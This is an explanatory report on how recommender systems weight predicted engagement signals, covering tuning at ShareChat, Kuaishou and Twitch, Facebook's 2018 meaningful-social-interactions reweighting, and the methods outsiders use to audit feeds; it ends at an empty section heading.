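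Retention was too noisy to guide the search even with this much data. The margin of error for the chosen weights extended to a 300% increase in retention, which no change to a feed could plausibly produce. The team instead used a "learnt reward", a combination of faster measures fitted to past A/B tests so that it would miss as few real effects on the long-term goal as possible and rarely get their direction wrong.

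ShareChat then tested the chosen weights against its hand-tuned ones for 14 days on two short-video platforms. The second test, on platform B, used different weights for different feeds. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for each change.

| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on the platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
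| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The method raised the learnt reward on both platforms, as intended, but retention clearly rose only on platform B. On platform A, the estimated change in retention was almost zero, which could mean that the gain was too small to detect or that the learnt reward was a poor surrogate for retention there. Using separate weights for each feed may also have helped platform B.

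Kuaishou let software choose new weights every time someone's app requested more videos. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Eight models predicted reactions such as viewing time, likes, follows and comments. A neural network then used the user's profile, recent behaviour and the available videos to set eight weights between 0 and 4. The app showed the six videos with the highest weighted scores.

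The system records how long the user stays away after each session and learns to choose weights that shorten these gaps. Future gaps count too, but each counts 95% as much as the one before. To reduce the noise from outside events, the engineers divided each gap by a prediction of its length. They trained separate networks for very active and less active users so that the habits of heavy users wouldn't dominate. Because the gaps take a long time to observe, they also added an immediate reward for viewing time and interactions.

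Cai and colleagues compared this system with weights found by the cross-entropy method. After about 100 days, people in the test group were opening the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. On a service with 100 million daily users, that would be 200,000 more people each day. Retention was up 0.053% the next day and 0.063% after seven days.

The Kuaishou system learns to increase viewing time and interactions as well as retention, because its training formula gives the immediate reward the same weight as the reward for quick returns. The team's description of the method as directly optimising retention is therefore only partly true. The live test compared the whole method with the old one, so it can't show how much of the gain came from each part.

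Automating the weights this way also makes a feed harder to describe to outsiders. X can publish its weights in a table because it uses fairly few. Kuaishou's weights can differ from person to person and from one screenful to the next, so an outsider would need the trained network and the user's data to know how much weight a like received.

### Different weights for new and loyal viewers

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, still sets its weights by hand, with a separate set for each of two groups of viewers. Gu, Tavares and colleagues presented the system in September 2026 in *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming*. The system ranks channels by a weighted sum of five predictions: that the viewer will watch for a short time, watch for a long time, chat, follow the channel, or spend money.

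Some of these actions are rare and slow to appear. Viewers click on a recommended channel nearly 90 times as often as they follow one, and they may watch a channel for weeks before following it. Twitch therefore counts a chat, a follow or a purchase as a success if it happens within 14 days of the recommendation. For chat, this gave the models about 12 times as many positive examples to learn from. A longer window would capture more actions, but it would also credit recommendations for actions they had little to do with and make the models rely on older data.

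Twitch's weights mostly favour short viewing for new and occasional viewers, because it wants them to find something to watch and come back. For dedicated viewers, it puts more weight on long viewing, chatting, following and spending. The same channel can therefore rank differently for two people even if the models make identical predictions for both. Twitch keeps the weights secret, but its engineers shortlisted them using past data and chose the final ones through repeated A/B tests.

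Twitch introduced the system in three stages, each with a 14-day experiment. Adding the new predictions raised daily viewers by 0.09% and revenue per dedicated viewer by 0.56%. Using separate weights for the two groups then raised daily viewers by 0.15% among new and occasional viewers, but the overall change of 0.03% was too small to distinguish from chance. Finally, replacing several of the separate models with a single one raised daily viewers by another 0.08%. Only the second experiment tested a change in the weights alone, so most of the measured growth came with better or additional predictions.

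The reported result for the second stage probably overstates the gain a little, because it comes from the best-performing weights. If a company tests ten sets of weights that are all exactly as good as the current ones, the one that scores best will, by chance, appear better by about 1.5 standard errors on average (the standard error is the usual measure of an estimate's random error). In a test as precise as ShareChat's on platform A, that would be an apparent retention gain of roughly 0.04%, not far below the 0.053% that Kuaishou measured. A company can guard against this by testing the best-performing weights again on new users.

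### How small the gains are

Even the largest services work with gains of this size. Meta's biggest Reels improvement raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%, which is five or six extra visits a year for someone who opens the app ten times a day. Meta got this gain from a faster model that used more of each person's history, and did not mention changing the weights.

Small gains add up. For example, 64 improvements of 0.15% each would raise sessions by 10%. Time spent seems easier to increase. Meta reported that time on Instagram had grown by more than 10% in a year, largely because of better recommendations. Meta also uses AI agents to help test ranking changes, which should let it try more of them.

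A test can also miss small harms. Suppose each of those 64 changes made people 0.1% less satisfied, and the company's surveys could detect only changes of 1% or more. Every change would pass, and together they would reduce satisfaction by about 6%. To notice the drop, the company would have to compare the current feed with one from before the changes, for example by keeping some users on the old version.

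Li, Meta's finance chief, described the increases in reshares and time spent as strong signs that the system was matching people with the right content. They may be, but YouTube's experience with watch time shows that engagement measures like these can rise for other reasons.

### Which signals deserve a large weight

Milli and colleagues approach the choice of weights from the other direction. They start with what the user would value on reflection and ask which weights would best deliver it. In their model, two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed, and one of them has made the better item. The feed ranks them by a weighted sum of predicted actions. Three properties of an action then matter:

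- Value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to take the action on the better item than on the worse one.
- Noise is the random error in the prediction, which tends to be larger when the company has little data.
- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs a producer to increase the action without improving the item.

If the errors in different predictions are unrelated, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

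weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction error

For example, suppose a user is 6 percentage points more likely to like the better item, and the prediction of likes has a typical error of 3 points. The user is only 4 points more likely to click on the better item, but the typical error for clicks is 2 points. Dividing each difference by the square of its error gives likes a weight of 6 ÷ 9 = 0.67 and clicks a weight of 4 ÷ 4 = 1. Clicks get 1.5 times as much weight, even though likes are the better sign of value, because the feed can predict clicks more accurately.

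The weights that are best for the user don't depend on how easy an action is to fake. In the model, faking an action is equally hard for both producers, so they put the same effort into clickbait or begging for comments, and the better item is as likely to win as it would be without that effort. The producers are worse off because each has to make the effort just to keep up, so the weights that are best for them favour actions that are hard to fake.

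This result depends heavily on producers being equally willing to mislead people. If one is more willing, as in Cunningham's example of honest and dishonest publishers, their efforts no longer cancel out and the worse item can win. Milli and colleagues point out that the result would also fail if the effort made the item better for the user. In practice, a company that cares about its users has good reason to worry about faking.

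A company learns little from ordinary A/B tests about how creators will respond to new weights. A creator's audience includes people in both the test group and the comparison group, so a creator has little reason to change their videos for a trial that affects a small share of viewers. Creators respond after the company applies the new weights to everyone, when no comparison group remains. Milli and colleagues note that experiments on producers are possible but hard to run alongside the usual tests on users.

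The researchers tested the rule for users on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they took the links with at least 100,000 views and ranked them by six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry. At the time, Facebook gave every reaction except "like" five times the weight of a like. To approximate value, the researchers counted a "love" as one unit and gave every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with "love".

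The weights from their rule produced more value by this measure than Facebook's weights did, and more than weights that accounted for value-faithfulness but ignored noise. The top links also included less material that fact-checkers had rated false and came from more reliable websites, although the rule did not use fact-checkers' ratings or information about website reliability.

That last finding is more convincing because fact-checks and website ratings are independent of the reactions. The gain in value is less convincing because the researchers used the same six reactions both to define value and to rank the links. They also gave everyone the same ranking and worked from past data, so no user saw the resulting feed. Still, the study shows that a company could derive its weights from an explicit definition of value, whereas A/B tuning treats the best weights as those that bring people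 back.

### What counts as a successful view

Before a company can choose a weight for viewing, it has to decide what counts as a view, and that decision can change what people see. TikTok's formula, for example, includes the chance of a "play", but the published version doesn't specify how long a play has to last.

In *Formulating Video Watch Success Signals for Recommendations on Short Video Platforms*, a 2023 study at ShareChat, Saket, Velugoti and Mehrotra compared two simple definitions of a successful view. One required watching for more than 20 seconds, and the other required watching more than half the video. They used a week of data covering 41 million users and 14.5 million Hindi videos.

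Watching 15 seconds of a 20-second clip counts as a success under the half-video rule but not under the 20-second rule. Watching three minutes of a seven-minute report counts only under the 20-second rule. The half-video rule therefore labels more views of short videos as successes, while the 20-second rule labels more views of long ones. A clip of 20 seconds or less can never pass the 20-second rule, however much people enjoy it, unless replays count.

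To reduce this bias, the team designed a score that combines viewing time with its rank among views of videos of similar length. Watching for 15 seconds earns more credit if most people leave a video of that length after five. The new score correlated better with retention than the simple definitions did, although the correlations were weak (around 0.1).

ShareChat's videos about politics and news tended to be longer than the rest. When the team trained one recommender on the half-video rule and another on the new score, the second recommended more politics and news. These were offline comparisons, so they don't show how users would have responded. But a team that adopted the new score because it tracked retention better would also have chosen, intentionally or not, a feed with more politics and news.

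## What happened when Facebook reweighted its feed in 2018?

In early 2018 Facebook began ranking its main feed, then called the News Feed, with a points system named meaningful social interactions, or MSI. The public knows more about MSI than about most ranking systems because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the company's civic integrity team, copied internal documents before leaving in 2021 and gave them to US regulators and Congress. Journalists call these documents the Facebook Papers.

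Facebook reweighted its feed after comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017, according to Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. People had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional material was part of the cause.

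Facebook publicly justified the change on the grounds of well-being. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with others. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, promised a feed with less "consuming media in isolation". In an internal training video, an employee described an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, but also said that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

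### Five weeks to choose the weights

Facebook's feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and wanted a formula by the end of the year. Metz's 2021 CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December in which staff asked how to choose the weights scientifically in little more than a month.

More than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries answered a survey about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who was interacting with them than about the form the interaction took. Many put little value on having a post reshared, because they saw resharing as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

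The team also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. It used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. By this logic, a comment deserves a high weight if it leads the recipient to post again, whether or not anyone else enjoys reading it.

Metz gives the resulting weights for the first half of 2018. Facebook multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The last two columns apply the multipliers for members of the same group (0.5) and for strangers (0.3).

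| Interaction | Points | Same group | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. The figure for events is less certain than the others because Hagey and Horwitz list five points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP.

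Ten significant comments were therefore worth 300 points before any multiplier, but only 150 if they came from members of the same group and 90 if they came from strangers. The discount for strangers followed the survey's main finding, but it also applied to their likes, so one significant comment was still worth 30 likes from the same person. A reshare with a few words added also earned 30 points, even though many people in the survey said they cared little about reshares.

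The formula took no account of what a comment said. Five words of abuse earned as much as five words of congratulation.

Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the surveys looked limited, since the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought a change of this size needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". He also doubted that a formula built around friends suited countries such as Myanmar, where people used Facebook more as a news service. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had run three tests at different strengths before launch. She said MSI was no "sea change", because the feed's ranking had already used likes, comments and shares.

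### More interactions, and a disagreement about time

The change worked at first by Facebook's own measures. According to an internal research note from November 2019 that Metz read, MSI was "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018 and increased interactions between users, the number of daily users, and revenue. Hagey and Horwitz describe a more modest success, saying that the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved daily use. Both accounts can be right, because users given a new ranking in an A/B test can be more active than the comparison group while activity falls in both groups.

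In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and staff expected to recover the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September the company had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of the two. Facebook had reorganised the feed around MSI because it tracked the company's top-level goals, but about a year later, in early 2019, the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer helped to increase sessions and that better ranking of public content would do more.

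Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. One memo found that people trusted posts from close connections more and found them more meaningful, as Facebook had intended. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the effects of the weight on reshares and comments outweighed this benefit.

The two newspaper accounts conflict on whether people spent more or less time on Facebook after the change. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted when announcing the change. Metz, citing the 2019 note, reports that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds.

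The best-known figure comes from Facebook (2018), which announced on 31 January that it had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users, or about 5% of use according to Axios' *Facebook beats on earnings but says less time being spent on platform* (2018). Facebook had made the changes behind this cut, which included showing fewer viral videos, in the last quarter of 2017, before it launched MSI, so the figure doesn't settle what effect MSI had.

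The most likely explanation is that one account covers all of Facebook and the other only the feed. In Facebook's *META Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Zuckerberg said that passive video viewing was down and some kinds of sharing were up, while the finance chief, David Wehner, declined to give a figure for overall time spent. If people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook and read more in the feed, both accounts would be correct. But the feed took up most of the time people spent on Facebook, so the percentage drop elsewhere would have to be larger than the rise in the feed. The two accounts may also cover different periods, and neither includes the numbers.

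In a note to staff after Haugen's testimony in October 2021 (*Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*), Zuckerberg defended Facebook by writing that it had made the change knowing people would spend less time there, and asked whether a company that put profits first would do that. Such a company might make the change if it believed that people who talked to their friends were more likely to keep coming back. Daily users and revenue both rose under MSI, according to the 2019 note.

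### How publishers and parties responded

In the autumn of 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about animals or self-care were doing poorly. He wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

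The points system makes the complaint plausible. If all 16,000 comments had been significant and between strangers, they would have earned 144,000 points. A holiday photo with ten significant comments and 50 likes, all from close friends and so not discounted, would have earned 350. Facebook ranked posts by how each viewer was likely to react, so the BuzzFeed post would not have ranked 400 times higher in anyone's feed. But a team trying to raise total MSI had a strong reason to show people posts that started arguments.

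Peretti also had a stake, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 from the previous six months. Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses. Breitbart lost 46% even though it published provocative material, so giving arguments a high weight evidently did not protect every publisher that started them.

A Facebook researcher followed up in November 2018 and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments. The researcher warned that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". The finding is a correlation, and upsetting news might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Still, it shows that a publisher looking at its own figures would have seen negativity rewarded. Haugen's lawyers later cited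 a similar internal finding in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, accusing Facebook of misleading investors about MSI, as CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* reported. Facebook answered that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed.

Other staff looked at reshares and wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent" among them. A formula that rewards reshares will give extra exposure to whatever is common among reshared posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said in reply to the reporting that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

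In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote up complaints they had heard from political parties on a trip to Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

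A Washington Post report from Warsaw, reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021), is the best check on what the Polish parties said. Dominik Batorski, founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analysed public data on the parties' posts for the newspaper. He found that negative posts were more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. This supports the parties' account. But the opposition party Civic Platform seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's researchers never named the party that went to 80% negative posts, so it may have been another one. If it was one of these two, its official page does not fit the account well. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere.

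Smaller parties disagreed about whom the system helped. A social media manager for the left-wing Razem party complained that "Facebook wants blood" and said that posts without it rarely reached people outside the party's circle. The far-right Confederation had the largest following of any Polish party and credited Facebook with about 70% of its success. Its social media chief called the formula a "hate algorithm" but was content with it. The party also had young, enthusiastic supporters, who would have helped it under most ranking systems. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokeswoman, objected that counts of reactions and comments do not show how many people saw a post. Facebook did not publish that number.

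The parties had reasons to blame Facebook for tactics that voters disliked, so they may have exaggerated how much changed, even if they were right about what the feed rewarded.

### Downstream MSI

Facebook's integrity staff began proposing fixes in 2019. That April, a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither follow nor know the original poster. Staff later concentrated on a part of the formula called downstream MSI, which raised a post in someone's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it.

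A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose a viewer has a 1% chance of writing a significant comment on a post, which adds 0.3 points to the post's score, and a 0.5% chance of resharing it. If a reshare would lead to 200 more points of interaction among other people, the downstream term adds 1 point. The post then ranks high mainly because of how other people might respond if this viewer reshares it.

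In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false material, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change beyond those subjects and a few high-risk countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. According to Stepanov's memo, he was open to testing the idea but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Zuckerberg was judging a fix to MSI by its effect on MSI, so any fix that stopped people from sharing inflammatory posts would tend to be rejected.

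In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the company had decided that the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### The price of an angry face

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016, and from 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes. Staff reasoned that a reaction took slightly more effort than a like and so showed a stronger response. According to Nieman Lab (2021), one employee asked at the time whether the weight would fill the feed with controversial posts. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces what happened after the change.

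An angry reaction is hard to interpret. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click it to show that they disliked something, although doing so would bring them more posts like that. The laughing face is also hard to interpret, because people in Myanmar take it as an insult when the post isn't meant to be funny.

Facebook lowered the weights in steps, with all reactions treated alike until September 2020.

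| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine material. Staff proposed cutting the weight of angry reactions that year, but managers rejected a worldwide change because they did not want to value one emotion above another. Their caution had some basis because, as one employee pointed out, posts that make people angry may be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government.

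Research showing that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts finally helped to change the decision. Public relations also played a part. Metz quotes a July 2020 proposal in which staff chose between weights of 0 and 0.5 after asking the communications department which would be easier to defend.

After Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. The steady activity is less surprising given how rare angry reactions were. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have supplied only about 2% of the points from these three. But they were concentrated on a small class of posts, where they could make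 a large difference to the ranking.

This is some of the best evidence in the papers that a weight changes what people see, since it describes exposure after Facebook changed the formula. The published accounts don't include the size of the effect or how the data scientists measured it. Facebook also revised other weights at about the same time. For example, it stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each and had become a way to push posts up the feed.

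Lever said that Facebook kept studying what gave people bad experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so it could show less of it. Very high scores made some posts hard to demote. An average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving such a score, one of Facebook's standard penalties, left the post at the top of the feed. Live video also caused problems, with a weight that could reach 600 until Facebook capped it at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

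### What internal memos can prove

The Facebook Papers contain more than 1,300 documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. Haugen chose what to copy, and her lawyers used the documents to support at least eight complaints against the company. Gizmodo published many of the documents with help from outside experts, but withheld the first and third parts of a series explaining MSI because they contained sensitive information. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin call the record "fragmented" and note that employees disagreed in the comments. Zuckerberg complained that critics had taken the research out of context to build a false story.

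These limits do little to weaken the evidence about what Facebook did. A note listing the weights is good evidence of what they were, especially as reporters at several news organisations read the documents and largely agree on the weights. Lever also confirmed that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero in 2021. The memos are good evidence that staff warned of harm and that managers rejected some of the remedies.

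The memos quoted in the press do not show that Facebook set out to make people angry. Zuckerberg called that accusation "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want to appear beside angry posts. His reply does not address the data scientists' criticism that the formula had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is surely true, but the memos don't claim that it was.

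It is harder to tell whether MSI made politicians nastier, because ordinary A/B tests are poor at measuring how the people who write posts respond to new weights. Outsiders have tried to compare behaviour before and after the change. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected the lists of public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and analysed posts from a sample of those pages and groups between 2012 and 2023. They used the years before each change they studied to forecast what would have happened without it. The share of posts that were political was 15.5% above the forecast in the first year after the 2018 change, and 22.1% above it over four years. If the share would otherwise have been 18%, the average for the whole period, the first-year rise would take it to about 21%.

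The number of political posts hardly changed, so the total must have been about 13% below the forecast. Zaman and colleagues suggest that Facebook had filtered out non-political posts, but their data cover what pages published, not what Facebook showed, and ranking a post lower does not delete it. A more plausible explanation is that pages with less to gain from the new formula posted less. This is also uncertain, because the four years included a presidential election and the pandemic, and the researchers call their estimates directional.

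Comparing Facebook with another platform can rule out some of these alternatives. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US parties' posts on Facebook and Twitter from 2016 to 2021. By autumn 2018, engagement with local Republican pages had risen sharply on Facebook but not on Twitter. National events should have affected both platforms, so something specific to Facebook or its users probably caused the rise. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, noted that the timing fitted the 2018 change, but said nobody could identify the cause without access to the algorithm.

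## How can outsiders measure what an objective does to a feed?

The direct way to learn what a feed's weights do is to run an A/B test that changes only the weights. Companies run tests like this constantly but publish few of them. Outsiders have to rely on what a company discloses, what they can observe through accounts and volunteers, and what they can rebuild on their own computers.

Only published code and leaked documents contain the objective itself, but they don't show how much exposure a weight produces. Outsiders lack the trained models that make the predictions. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) points out that outsiders also have limited access to the inventory, the full pool of posts the system could have shown a person. Code is therefore most useful for suggesting what to look for, such as whether posts that attract replies get extra exposure.

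### Test accounts

Researchers can test a feed with automated accounts, called sock puppets. They vary one thing between otherwise identical accounts, such as location or how long each account watches certain videos, and record every post the feed serves. A difference between the accounts' feeds should then come from that one thing.

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months repeating earlier audits. In each test, two new accounts scrolled through four sessions of 250 videos each, about a day apart, and only one account performed the action being tested, such as liking videos about food or pets. Even accounts that did the same things saw very different videos. The hashtags on those videos overlapped by about 10% on average, compared with 35% in a study more than three years earlier. An audit can detect an action's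 effect only if it is larger than the differences between accounts that behave identically.

The earlier studies had concluded that following a creator changed a feed the most, whereas the rerun suggested that viewing time did. TikTok may have changed its ranking in between, or its recommender may never have received most of the test accounts' likes and follows. When the team used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of the test accounts, those actions were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for human users who had only used the website.

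TikTok also banned five of the accounts during the study and 15 more afterwards. Meßmer and Degeling warn in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) that some systems might detect a test account and treat it differently, and that most platforms forbid such accounts. Noise is easier to reduce. For example, the TikTok audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) copied accounts from the same initial run, so they shared a history and differed only in the feed control under test.

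An audit's result can also depend on how many accounts the researchers' test accounts follow. *Auditing the audits* (2024) examined this on a simulated service resembling Twitter. For users who followed between 10 and 100 accounts, the median post was 2.8 hours old in a chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in a ranked one. When users followed realistic numbers of accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit using test accounts that follow few others would have found an age gap of two hours, when the gap for the wider population was nearly four.

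Newer audits use a language model to select each account's actions. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from census and survey data and gave each one to 80 accounts. The model selected whether an account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The team varied the age, gender or location of some accounts with the same persona to test whether X responds to the profile itself. On average, X barely responded, although individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as expected by chance.

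If the language model makes unusual choices, it should make them for every account with the same persona, so the resulting bias should largely cancel out when those accounts are compared with each other. The bias would still affect estimates of what a typical person sees.

### Records from real users

In data donation, real users volunteer records of their feeds, either by installing software that captures what they see or by requesting their history from the company and passing it on. The browser add-on used in *Auditing the audits* recorded 739 active Twitter users viewing posts 16.7 million times. They saw a median of 30 posts per session and liked or retweeted about 0.7% of what they saw. Records like these show what people see and how far they scroll. But people who agree to install a tracker may differ from everyone else, and the data don't show what they would have seen under other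 weights.

Researchers can partly measure what an objective does to a feed by comparing a volunteer's ranked feed with their chronological one. The Twitter audit *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), for example, measured an author's amplification as the number of their posts in people's ranked feeds minus the number in the same people's chronological feeds. Because this compares two feeds for the same person, differences between people don't skew the result.

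Researchers can also use a browser extension to reorder the feed by whatever rule they want to test. X's website loads about 35 posts at a time, and the extension intercepts each batch, scores the posts, and reorders them before they appear. It can also record clicks and viewing time, and insert short surveys between posts. Piccardi and colleagues used this method with 1,256 people on X for ten days. The first batch took about three seconds longer to load, but only 24 participants mentioned a delay.

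Reordering X's feed with a browser extension isolates the effect of post order on real people without the company's permission. Its main weakness is that X has already chosen the posts. If X selects for engagement, the extension may have only high-engagement posts to rearrange, so it can demote posts more easily than it can find better ones to promote. It also works only on desktop computers, and participants may keep using the ordinary feed on their phones. If people stop reacting to a type of post because the extension has buried it, X's own system may send them less of it, so the measured effect would include the platform's response as well as the researchers' change.

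### Experiments with the company, and changes for everyone

Morosini and colleagues regard experiments run by the platforms as the strongest way to identify an effect. These experiments combine real users, random assignment and full records of exposure, but they are rare, and the company decides whether to allow them. The best-known experiments, at Twitter and Meta, compared ranked feeds with chronological feeds, so they tested the whole ranking system rather than its weights.

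Before-and-after studies examine the effects of a change that a company made for everyone, as Facebook did in 2018. These studies, including the outside research on Facebook's change, usually rely on public posts instead of records of what people saw, and they struggle to rule out other causes. X's published weights should make such studies easier, because outsiders can now see roughly when a weight changed. But X changed several weights between August and December 2026, so even exact dates might not show which weight caused an effect.

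### Amplified compared with what?

A chronological feed is only one possible baseline for measuring amplification. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical treatment of how platforms distribute attention, shows how much the choice of baseline changes what counts as amplified. A platform amplifies everything compared with posting on a private server, but if the baseline is the average post, it amplifies whatever gets more views than average, even if only because more people wanted to see it.

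Most studies use a chronological feed as the baseline, and its bias towards frequent posters can change the answer. Suppose someone follows ten friends who each post three times a day and a news outlet that posts 70 times a day. If they read 20 posts, a chronological feed would show them about 14 from the outlet and six from friends. A ranked feed that shows ten posts from the outlet and ten from friends has cut the outlet's exposure by 29%. But compared with a feed that gives all 11 accounts an equal share, about 1.8 posts each, the same ranked feed has multiplied the outlet's exposure by five and a half. People may also have found many of the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations, so the list of followed accounts isn't a neutral starting point either.

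TikTok's main feed has no obvious chronological version, so researchers have to construct a baseline. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used both the mix of videos each test account saw before the feed began to adapt to it and an average from other test accounts. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes instead that a system amplifies a topic if people who get little value from that topic consistently end up consuming it. This definition is closer to what critics usually mean by amplification, but applying it requires knowing what people value.

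The measured effect also depends on whether researchers count the people who saw at least one post from a group of accounts (reach) or the total number of views (impressions). In *Auditing the audits*, ranking reduced one group's reach by 9.7% but increased its impressions by 34.4%. Fewer people saw the group's posts, but those who did viewed them about 50% more often on average. Researchers who used only one of these measures could describe the same accounts as suppressed or amplified, depending on which they chose.

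### Which part of the system caused it?

When researchers switch off a ranked feed, they remove recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and change both the order of posts and the rules on variety and repeated authors. They therefore measure the combined effect of all these changes.

Suppose 12% of the posts in a ranked feed are advice about dieting, compared with 6% in the chronological feed. The weights may favour dieting, but the increase could also come from adding posts by strangers. If half of the ranked feed comes from strangers, and dieting makes up 18% of their posts and 6% of the rest, the recommended posts account for the whole increase, and changing the weights might be the wrong remedy. Comparing only posts from followed accounts removes this confusion, but the result still combines the effects of the weights, the variety rules and errors in the predictions.

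A company can test an objective's effect by changing only the weights, as Twitch did in one of its experiments. Outsiders can do so only in a simulation. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking system from the published code, fitted simulated users to a collection of real posts, and changed only the rule that combines the predictions. Different weights did little to reduce the advantage of posts that linked to unreliable websites, and sometimes increased it. The advantage shrank considerably under a rule that held a post back until its predicted replies and quotes reached a threshold.

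In that simulation, using a weighted sum mattered more than the choice of weights, because the sum let many likes make up for a lack of replies. The finding held across 46 variations of the set-up, but Li and Gao lacked full access to X's internal logs, so their predictions only approximate X's. They also treat replies as a sign of careful thought, which Facebook's experience with comments gives reason to doubt.

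### What happens when everyone gets the change?

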